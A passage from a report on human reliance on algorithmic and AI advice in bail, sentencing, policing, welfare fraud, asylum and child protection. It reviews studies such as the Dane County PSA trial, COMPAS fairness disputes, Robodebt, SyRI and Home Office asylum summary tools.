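| Change one thing | If refusals of correct advice fall | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
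| Attribute the same advice to a human specialist | The AI label was putting people off | The content or the user's own knowledge matters more |
| Let staff consult the AI in private | They were worried about colleagues' opinions | Reputation is probably not the main cause |
| Show users how earlier advice that they overruled turned out | They lacked feedback | They have other reasons, or the record is too short to persuade them |
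| Tell users how often the AI is right in cases like this one | They lacked evidence beforehand | They may think that a wrong switch is very costly |
| State in writing who answers for a decision that follows the AI | They feared blame | Responsibility is probably not the main cause |

Each test should also include wrong advice, because a new label or a promise of protection from blame may simply make people more compliant.

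Before anyone knows the result, the organisation should also ask users to write down why they rejected the advice. Once they learn that the advice was right, they may invent a better reason or forget a good one. A reviewer who doesn't know the outcome either can then read the notes and judge whether each rejection was reasonable given what the user knew. A doctor who writes "the patient faints when she stands up" has found a gap in the system's information. If twenty doctors write "no time to read it", the organisation has a different problem, which none of the experiments on trust would have revealed.

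## Advising courts and police about risk

After an arrest in the United States, a judge or another court official decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The main concern is pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or committing a new crime. The official isn't supposed to assess guilt or punish anyone at this stage. Bail is therefore one of the few legal decisions that depend mostly on a prediction, and many courts use a statistical score to help make that prediction.

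### How a pretrial score works

Developers build a risk score from the records of defendants whom judges have released. They look for facts associated with misconduct, such as earlier convictions, and assign points to each. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a scoring system that a large mid-Atlantic city used from 2016 to 2020. A defendant could collect up to 73 points for the risk of missing court and up to 30 for the risk of a new arrest. The software converted each total into a score from 1 to 6. The judge saw both scores and a recommendation, along with facts that the software ignored, such as a note that the defendant was homeless.

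The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) works in much the same way. Scientists funded by the foundation Arnold Ventures built it from past cases. According to the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School, it uses criminal history and age but not race or gender. It produces two scores from 1 to 6 and a warning flag for violent crime. A second formula combines these with local policies and resources to recommend conditions of release, including whether the defendant should pay cash bail.

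A score estimates how often people with similar records get into trouble, but a recommendation also depends on how much risk justifies jailing someone before trial. In the mid-Atlantic city, the top score for new crime always produced a recommendation to detain, which affected about 16% of cases. A judge could accept the risk estimate and still think the city had set the threshold too low.

### Selective labels

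Researchers call the lack of outcomes for detained defendants the selective-labels problem, because judges' decisions select which cases have a known outcome. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 80 and jails the other 20, who made threats at the hearing that the records don't mention. If police rearrest 16 of the 80, an algorithm trained on these cases will estimate a 20% risk for all 100 and predict four new arrests among the 20 in jail if they are released. The true number might be 12, so a study that recommended releasing them would miss eight of the 12 arrests.

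Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences between judges to get round part of the problem. In New York City, chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets, and some judges release many more people than others. The researchers took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, since their outcomes were known. They simulated jailing the riskiest of them, as ranked by an algorithm, until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. Because the simulation only added people to jail, the researchers did not have to guess what detained defendants would have done if released.

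The algorithm chose whom to jail much better than the stricter judges did, who drew their extra detainees from all levels of risk. By using the algorithm, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing 48.2% as many extra people. Judges released 48.5% of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date.

The study's best-known estimates are that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. The algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the estimates assume that these people would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. The 20 people who made threats show how that assumption could be wrong, although Kleinberg and colleagues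 still found gains after allowing for some hidden differences. The estimates also assume that only misconduct matters, but a judge might release a single mother partly for her children's sake.

A more basic limitation for an organisation buying a score as advice is that the simulation replaces the judge's ranking with the algorithm's, so it measures the potential gain if judges follow the algorithm. To find out how much of that gain a court would get, researchers have to observe what judges do when they can ignore the algorithm's advice.

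### What judges do with scores

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this with a randomised trial. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials called commissioners received the PSA's scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. They calculated the recommendation in every case, even when the commissioner didn't see it.

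| Share of cases | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both favoured release without payment | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both favoured cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Only the PSA favoured cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the official favoured cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Officials agreed with the PSA in about 70% of cases when they couldn't see it and about 76% when they could. A court that measured only the 76% would have greatly overestimated the PSA's influence. Overall use of cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% without the PSA to 25.6% with it.

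Random assignment also helped the researchers deal with selective labels. Nobody can count the people who received cash bail but would have behaved well without it. But both halves of the trial should contain about the same proportion of people who would behave well. If officials with the PSA correctly release 20 more such people per 1,000 defendants, they must impose unnecessary bail on 20 fewer. This reasoning holds as long as the PSA affects defendants only through the official's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between officials with and without the PSA.

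They also estimated that if the county had followed every PSA recommendation, it would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the officials did, particularly on non-white defendants. How much this matters depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, the officials alone were clearly preferable if an unnecessary bail order was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then missed court. The PSA alone was not clearly preferable at any ratio the researchers tested, from 0.01 to 100.

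The trial's final results were similar. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that the PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, the share released without payment fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group committed new crimes, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness didn't change significantly either. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Kosuke Imai and colleagues, 2020), found tentative signs that the PSA made officials more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

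Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the decisions changed but the results didn't. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to pay. Neither explanation is certain, but if the second is right, even a perfect forecast could have prevented little crime through the bail decision. Before buying better predictions, a court should check that acting on them would change the results.

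After a 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment compulsory in bail decisions, judges changed their decisions but later partly returned to their earlier practice. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, compared more than a million criminal cases from before and after the law. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, but that more than half of the increase had disappeared by early 2016. Stevenson found only a small rise in the number of people who actually got out of jail, and missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. A three-month pilot would have made the reform look much more effective than it turned out to be. Because this was a comparison over time, other changes in Kentucky may have contributed to the results.

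The wording of the advice can matter as well as the risk estimate. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they didn't. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. These results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the personal risk a judge takes in making a decision. Like the doctor in the earlier example, a judge who releases someone on her own initiative may fear the blame if he reoffends, but a lenient recommendation gives her some protection.

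*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of the research, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This is an average effect, and it doesn't show whether judges are right when they depart from a score.

### Overrides that help and overrides that harm

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges had decided in the mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They rejected about 12% of recommendations to release but more than half of recommendations to detain.

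A judge might override a score simply because she is more lenient than the people who set the threshold. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the 85% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. Some of those people had been jailed, so the researchers estimated how they would have behaved from defendants with similar scores whom other judges had released. This was possible because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random. The estimates still depend on extrapolating from lenient judges to a judge who releases everyone below a given score, though several methods of extrapolation gave similar results.

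On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The 10% who beat the algorithm released about as many people as their colleagues and had similar years of experience, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

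Both groups of judges used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way, so the difference seems to come from how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also put too much weight on things that predicted little, such as an address in another state. They became more likely to jail low-risk people if another defendant had recently been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

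Banning overrides would therefore have improved most judges' decisions but made the best judges' decisions worse. The city could instead give judges figures on how their overrides as a whole compared with the algorithm.

These findings appear to conflict with those from Dane County, where following the algorithm every time would have been worse than leaving decisions to officials. This is partly because the two studies measured performance differently. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so a harsh threshold didn't count against an algorithm. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted every unnecessary recommendation of cash bail as an error, so the PSA's severity did count against it. The mid-Atlantic city had also developed its score on local defendants and updated it several times, and the score predicted misconduct well there. A court therefore can't assume that a score that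 outperforms judges elsewhere will outperform its own judges.

Spanish police overrule their risk score much less often. VioGén is a national system for women who report violence by a partner or former partner. A police officer answers questions about the case, and the software calculates a level of risk, which determines how much protection the woman receives. Officers can overrule the level, but Spanish officials told The New York Times in 2024 that officers accepted it about 95% of the time.

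That rate can't show whether officers rely too much on VioGén. An officer who decides whether a threat was serious enough to record has already put her judgement into the score, so she may have less reason to change it. But the rate would be just as high if officers who were short of time accepted the level without thinking about it. To tell the two apart, the police could have a second officer assess a random sample of cases without seeing the calculated level.

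Accepting a wrong score can do great harm. The Times described a judicial review of 98 killings in which VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. These figures don't give the system's error rate, because if most women who report abuse receive low ratings, many of the deaths could occur among them even though each faces less danger than a woman with a high rating. A high rating can also look wrong because the protection it triggered worked, as with the sepsis warning described earlier.

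### Why people disagree about whether a score is fair

Even with complete records, people could disagree about whether a score was correct. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates the risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that a high rating meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, about 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

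Both sets of figures are accurate. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, explained how in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Her result uses four quantities:

- p is the share of a group that reoffends.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of people who reoffend whom the score flags.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the score flags anyway.

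They are related by the identity

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × TPR

In a group of N people, the score correctly flags TPR × p × N. For each person it flags correctly, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV others. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that number by the (1 − p) × N people who don't reoffend gives the FPR.

The table shows two invented groups of 100 people, with the PPV and TPR both set at 60%.

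| | Group A (p = 50%) | Group B (p = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 30 | 12 |
| People who don't reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Flagged people who reoffend (PPV) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| False-positive rate | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group. No adjustment can make the positive predictive value (PPV), true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) all equal across the groups unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score never flags anyone wrongly.

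In Broward County, about 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. The TPRs were about 72% and 52%, respectively. With these figures, the identity gives FPRs of about 44% and 23%, which match ProPublica's apart from rounding. If COMPAS had had a PPV and TPR of 60% for both groups, the FPRs would still have been about 42% and 26%.

The choice between the measures depends partly on what a flag leads to. If it leads to jail, a false positive means an innocent person loses his liberty, so there is a strong case for making false-positive rates more equal. A false positive does almost no harm if the flag only leads to a text message about the next court date, and the court may then care more about whether flags identify people who need reminding. A court could equalise the false-positive rates by setting a higher threshold for one group, but it would then treat two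 people with the same estimated risk differently because of their race, which is unfair in another way and probably illegal in many places.

The identity also takes p as given, although the records measure arrests or charges rather than offences. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, p will be too high for that group, and no formula applied to the same records can be used to detect the error. Some people in that group who are counted as correctly flagged will be no more likely to offend than people in the other group who were never caught.

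In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Eric Loomis had denied taking part in a drive-by shooting but pleaded guilty to two charges connected with it. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, because the company kept its formula secret and the score described groups of offenders rather than him. The court upheld the sentence, but required reports containing a score to warn judges that the formula is secret, that the score is based on group data, and that some studies suggest it rates minority offenders as higher risk than it should.

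The warnings give a judge little to act on because she can't tell from them how large the problems are. It would help her more to know how many Wisconsin offenders with the same score reoffended, and how many offenders who didn't reoffend had also received it. ProPublica calculated such figures without seeing the formula, so trade secrecy needn't prevent a court from publishing them. The figures wouldn't satisfy Loomis's separate interest in seeing how his own record affected his score.

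Risk scores are also less suited to sentencing than to bail. A judge passing sentence has to consider punishment and the seriousness of the crime as well as future risk, so an accurate forecast may still be a poor guide to the right sentence. *Judging Risk* surveyed American judges and found that they were divided about using risk assessment in sentencing and that its use varied widely. Two offenders with the same record and score could therefore get different sentences because one judge used the score and the other ignored it.

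### Language models in court

A risk score does one task that researchers can test on thousands of cases, but courts now also deal with LLMs, which can attempt almost any legal task. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an LLM from Meta, the same facts about each Dane County defendant that the PSA uses, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Like the PSA's recommendations, its choices would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the officials' decisions. The test used one prompt and a model that is now outdated, so it is weak evidence about current LLMs, but it is a good reason to test any new model before showing its advice to a judge.

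So far, the most visible problem has been lawyers citing cases that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief containing decisions ChatGPT had invented. The problem continued as the models improved. In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with a claim in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist, and warned that lawyers who submit false material could face contempt proceedings. In October 2025, two American federal judges acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI to help draft court orders, which the judges had withdrawn after lawyers pointed out errors.

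An invented case is one of the easiest LLM errors to catch, because a lawyer can look it up in minutes. Someone has to read the law to notice that an LLM has misstated what a real case decided or left out the most important case. The number of fabricated citations that courts discover is therefore a poor measure of how often LLMs mislead lawyers. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which legal AI tools gave wrong or vague advice, though specialised tools did better than general ones.

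Courts have mostly made the user responsible for checking AI output. In July 2025, California's courts adopted a rule requiring any court that allows generative AI to have a written policy on its use, including steps to verify the output. The rule covers court staff and the administrative work of judges, while a separate, non-binding standard covers judges deciding cases. The High Court of Kerala, in India, went further that month and barred judges in its district courts from using AI to reach findings or write judgments. American federal courts proposed a rule of evidence that would require some machine-generated evidence to meet the same standard of reliability as an expert's testimony. The public could comment on the proposal until February 2026.

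These rules limit the use of LLMs, but they don't guarantee that a busy lawyer or clerk will check the output properly. A requirement to verify every citation is also much easier to enforce than a requirement to think independently about an LLM's argument.

Members of the public have mixed views on legal AI. Kieslich and colleagues surveyed 488 German adults in June 2025, using quotas for age, gender and education. Participants read a story in which a tenant and a landlord each ask an AI system for legal advice, fail to agree, and then have another AI system settle the dispute without a human judge. They rated whether the benefits outweighed the risks on a five-point scale, and the average was slightly favourable for both the advice (3.29) and the settlement (3.28). EU law, by contrast, classes AI that settles legal disputes as high-risk, but not a chatbot that advises a tenant.

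The participants worried most about errors, both in using AI for advice and in using it to settle the dispute. For advice, their next concern was whether the AI had the right information, while for settling the dispute it was the lack of a human element, such as empathy. The main benefits they saw were help with procedures and savings in time and money. Far fewer expected better or more neutral decisions. People who thought AI recommendations were generally fair were more favourable to both uses, but participants' opinions of the German courts made no detectable difference. That counts against the idea that people accept legal AI mainly because they have lost faith in judges.

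A dispute over rent also has much lower stakes than a prison sentence. Earlier German research that Kieslich and colleagues cite found that people considered it very risky for AI to decide legal cases and saw limited benefit to society. Some participants in the new survey would accept AI only if lawyers supervised it, and others wanted a human to settle the dispute however capable the AI was. A court that kept a judge in charge might satisfy the first group, provided the judge examined the AI's proposal carefully before approving it.

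## Advising officials where human rights are at stake

A bail decision depends mostly on a prediction, but an official deciding a benefit or asylum claim has to establish the facts about one person and apply a legal rule to them. An AI system can predict the outcomes of such claims well without giving the official a lawful reason to refuse one.

### What counts as correct advice

Suppose a benefits agency pays 10,000 people, of whom 200 are committing fraud. A scoring system flags 500 people, including 100 of the 200. Flagged people are ten times as likely to be committing fraud as recipients in general (20% against 2%), so the system is useful for choosing whose records to check. The score would be equally accurate if the agency used it to stop payments to everyone flagged, but 400 honest people would lose their money.

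A more accurate score would reduce the number of victims without making the refusals lawful. Even if 95 of every 100 flagged people were committing fraud, each of the other five would still have a right to a decision based on her own circumstances, with reasons she could contest. She can't disprove that most people with similar records are dishonest. The Dutch Council of State's Advisory Division made a related point about algorithms that predict the outcome of court cases, in an opinion that The Hague District Court (2020) quoted in a judgment on fraud detection. Some of these algorithms are fairly accurate, but they don't base their predictions on the merits of each case, so they can't supply the legal reasons that each case requires.

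In asylum cases, even a correct prediction about the claimant can be the wrong basis for a decision. To qualify as a refugee, a person needs a well-founded fear of persecution, and the US Supreme Court accepted in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987) that a one-in-ten chance can be enough. If ten claimants each faced that chance, a system that predicted they would all be safe at home would on average be right about nine of them, yet all ten could qualify as refugees.

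Past decisions are a poor standard for testing such a system. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the UK's borders inspectorate, includes the results of internal reviews of 3,040 decisions between November 2024 and October 2025. Reviewers rated 54% satisfactory. They found that 40% were unsatisfactory but probably had the right outcome, and that 6% probably had the wrong outcome or involved a critical failure on a matter such as safeguarding. A model trained to imitate these officials would learn their mistakes too. Scholars have called asylum systems "refugee roulette" because so much depends on who decides, according to a contribution to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law. AI might make decisions more consistent, but they might also be consistently biased.

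People claiming a right can also ask AI for advice, and different errors matter then. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she doesn't qualify for housing support. She may never apply, which leaves no decision to appeal against and no record of the mistake. If it had wrongly told her that she qualified, an official would have refused her application, usually with reasons and a right of appeal. An agency that offers such a chatbot should therefore measure how often it discourages people who qualify. Advice to the public can also harm someone who never sees it. In 2024, the news organisation The Markup found that New York City's chatbot for businesses was telling landlords they could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers, which is illegal there.

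### Fraud scores in the Netherlands

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) let Dutch agencies combine 17 categories of records, including tax, work, housing and benefits, to look for possible fraud. The software added points for each warning sign in a person's records, with more points for rarer signs. Analysts checked the people who scored above a cut-off, and the responsible minister sent the agencies a "risk report" on those who remained. A risk report meant only that someone was worth investigating, and an agency could not impose a penalty based on it alone.

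People had little chance to challenge a SyRI report about them. The authorities could keep a report for two years, and the person would find out only if they asked to see the register or if an investigation followed. The government kept the warning signs and the scoring model secret, even from The Hague District Court, arguing that people would otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore could not check the government's claim that SyRI used a simple decision tree and no self-learning software.

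In February 2020, the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that an agency could lawfully use risk profiles, but objected that nobody outside the system could verify how SyRI selected people. The analysts' check for errors did not resolve this objection, because their method for making the final selection was also secret.

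The court found that SyRI intruded into people's lives and created a risk of discrimination that the court had no means of assessing. It did not find that anyone had wrongly lost a benefit. The agencies had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. Investigators who look for fraud only in poor districts will find it only there, and the results will then seem to justify the choice of districts. An agency could also search secretly and selectively with a paper checklist, but software made it practical to combine so many records about so many people.

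The Dutch childcare-benefits affair did far more damage. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often demanded that they repay a whole year's benefits because of a small mistake, such as a missing signature, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry described the affair in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

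From 2013, the authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority later found its use unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials who reviewed the riskiest applications were not told why the model had selected them, so they had no reason they could test against the file.

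These two failures came from the model, but most of the harm came from the rules that officials then applied. People decided that a small mistake should cost a family the entire benefit. The highest administrative court upheld that interpretation until October 2019, so parents who appealed before then had little hope of winning. Investigators also pursued whole groups of families because they suspected a childminding agency, and they didn't need a model to do this. The tax authority would still have ruined families without the model, though perhaps different ones.

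### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused similar harm with a simple calculation and no machine learning. From 2015, the government compared the income benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match, the software could divide the annual figure by 26 and use the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported earning nothing. The software would then calculate a debt she didn't owe. The division is correct, but her entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight. The official inquiry into Robodebt found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules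 in the Social Security Act, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

Recipients had to disprove the debts, often by finding payslips that were several years old, and some of them won. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but the scheme continued until 2019. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, and the department avoided appeals that could have produced a public ruling. An agency can therefore lose repeatedly and keep using the same calculation on everyone else.

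The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The document comes from a government that had campaigned against its predecessor over the scheme, but a Federal Court case had established in late 2019 that the debts were unlawful, and the previous government itself cancelled all debts based on averaging. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. It also examined the cost of running, repairing and settling the scheme, and found the projected savings unrealistic.

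None of the errors was specific to AI. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm, since staff had previously investigated such discrepancies. Safeguards that applied only to machine learning would not have covered Robodebt, so it makes more sense to base them on how a system can affect people.

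### Summaries in British asylum cases

The UK Home Office now uses a tool like the one in the opening example, where an official reads a machine summary of an asylum claim. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, all asylum caseworkers have had access to the tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, since April 2026. It uses the LLM GPT-4o to summarise interview transcripts, which can be more than 50 pages long. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises information about conditions in claimants' home countries. Neither tool recommends granting or refusing asylum, but what a summary omits can influence the decision.

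The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots run between May and December 2024. Staff who had AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group, and an AI search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Reviewers who checked a sample of decisions found that a similar share were sound with and without the tools.

That comparison is weak evidence that the summaries are safe. Specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot didn't test how caseworkers respond to bad ones. The pilot was also small. If reviewers normally put 6% of decisions in the worst category, as in the inspectorate's figures, the Home Office would need about 1,200 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 9%. Staff logged 334 cases with summaries and 95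 without, and reviewers checked only some of them. The users interviewed said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but what people say about their own reliance is a poor guide to their behaviour.

In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Alex Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, stressed that decision-makers must still read all the evidence. If they do, it is unclear how the summaries saved the 23 minutes that the Home Office measured in time spent reviewing transcripts. A summary might help caseworkers read the full transcript faster by showing them what to look for, but it might also encourage them to skim. The Home Office could test whether caseworkers notice important facts that appear in the transcript but not in the summary. In the pilot, caseworkers couldn't easily trace statements in the summaries back to the interview, because the summaries contained no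 references to it.

Results from live use are worse, though they come from a different kind of check. The table combines the evaluation with figures from Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* and Illingworth's (2026) account of the freedom-of-information replies, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*.

| | Pilots, 2024 | Live use, April–July 2026 |
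|---|---|---|
| Summaries that specialists checked | All | 203, or about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases |
| Summaries that failed | 9% | 22% at the first check; 30 of the 56 that had a second check |
| Could missing information cause a failure? | Yes | Not by itself, although reviewers scored it |

The 30 summaries that failed the second check are 15% of the sample. If the Home Office chose the sample at random, the true failure rate is probably between 10% and 20%. The figures don't show that accuracy has fallen since the pilots, because a live summary could also fail for being unhelpful. But the live check could pass a summary that left out torture, which is the error a caseworker is least able to notice. Illingworth also found that 19 of the 203 summaries neither passed nor failed the first check, with no explanation.

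Claimants can't easily find the mistakes. A claimant can correct the record of her interview, but she doesn't see the summary. Norris told Parliament that the Home Office gives claimants no details of the tools it uses. A refused claimant can usually appeal to a tribunal, but she may never learn that a summary omitted something. Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* describes an opinion the group commissioned from three barristers, who concluded that failing to inform claimants probably breaks the law. The opinion isn't legally binding.

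No published case links a wrongful refusal to a summary, but this is little reassurance because the people who could recognise an omission don't know that a summary exists. The benefit is also uncertain. Electronic Immigration Network reports that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, though changes in staffing or policy could explain that. In the inspectorate's survey of July 2025, when few staff had used the summaries, 40% of the 137 decision-makers who gave an opinion agreed that AI tools had made them more productive, and 28% disagreed.

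A tired clerk could also leave torture out of a summary. The risk more specific to AI is that one model writes tens of thousands of case summaries, all in confident prose and with the same weaknesses. According to another contribution to Verfassungsblog, LLMs can oversimplify in ways that are harder to spot than plain falsehoods, and nobody can reliably trace why a model emphasised one fact over another.

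### Child protection staff who overrule scores

Officials can sometimes catch a system's errors, and the best evidence comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years. The score uses removal as a proxy for harm, though removal depends partly on the county's own decisions. For the highest scores, staff investigate by default and need a supervisor's approval to close the case instead.

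De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied how staff responded to software that displayed wrong scores in some cases because it had miscalculated some of its inputs. The researchers worked out the correct scores and compared them with the scores that staff saw. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

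Cheng and colleagues (2022) later studied four years of decisions and found that the gap between the shares of black and white children whose cases were investigated would have been 20 percentage points if staff had always followed the score. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. The Associated Press reported that staff disagreed with the score about a third of the time. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, for the same reasons that people disagree about whether bail scores are fair. Researchers also didn't randomly assign who saw a score in either study.

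Grimon and Mills's 2022 working paper, *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection*, describes a field experiment covering 4,681 children reported to an American child-protection agency. Teams of staff saw risk scores for only some of the children. Hospital admissions for injuries were 32% lower among the children whose scores the teams could see, and racial differences in contact with the agency narrowed.

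The teams didn't achieve this simply by investigating the children with the highest scores. Their discussion notes suggest that having the score let them focus on other details of each allegation. This is unusually good evidence because the researchers measured harm to children, not only agreement with the software. But serious injuries are rare, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and other agencies may use a score differently.

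Staff in Allegheny County could detect bad scores because they had other information, including what the caller had told them. A caseworker who reads only a summary has no other information to check it against.

### When the law treats advice as a decision

European law protects people more against automated decisions than against automated advice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and national or EU laws that contain suitable safeguards. At first sight, an agency can avoid Article 22 by having an official approve each result.

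The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a woman's credit score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman might have had no way to get the score explained, because the lender couldn't explain it and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to.

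The Hague District Court had left open whether a SyRI risk report was an automated decision, although it found that a report significantly affected people. After *SCHUFA*, an agency with a similar system would have to show how much its officials rely on the result. The court in *SCHUFA* did not say what share of scores a user must follow to count as drawing strongly on them. A high rate of agreement can't show that officials rely on the advice, because they may reach the same view independently, as they often did in Dane County. An agency could measure reliance by comparing decisions made with and without the advice, and the comparison would also be useful legal evidence.

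In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the same court explained what people can ask to know about an automated decision. A mobile-phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used her data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the outcome, for example that she would have passed with a higher income. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. In the SyRI case, the Dutch government had not given such information even to the judges.

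These rulings do not bind British courts, and the UK has loosened its own version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to make more kinds of solely automated decisions as long as they provide safeguards. A decision is solely automated if no one had "meaningful" involvement in it. The European Commission proposed a new wording of Article 22 in November 2025, so the EU's rule may change too.

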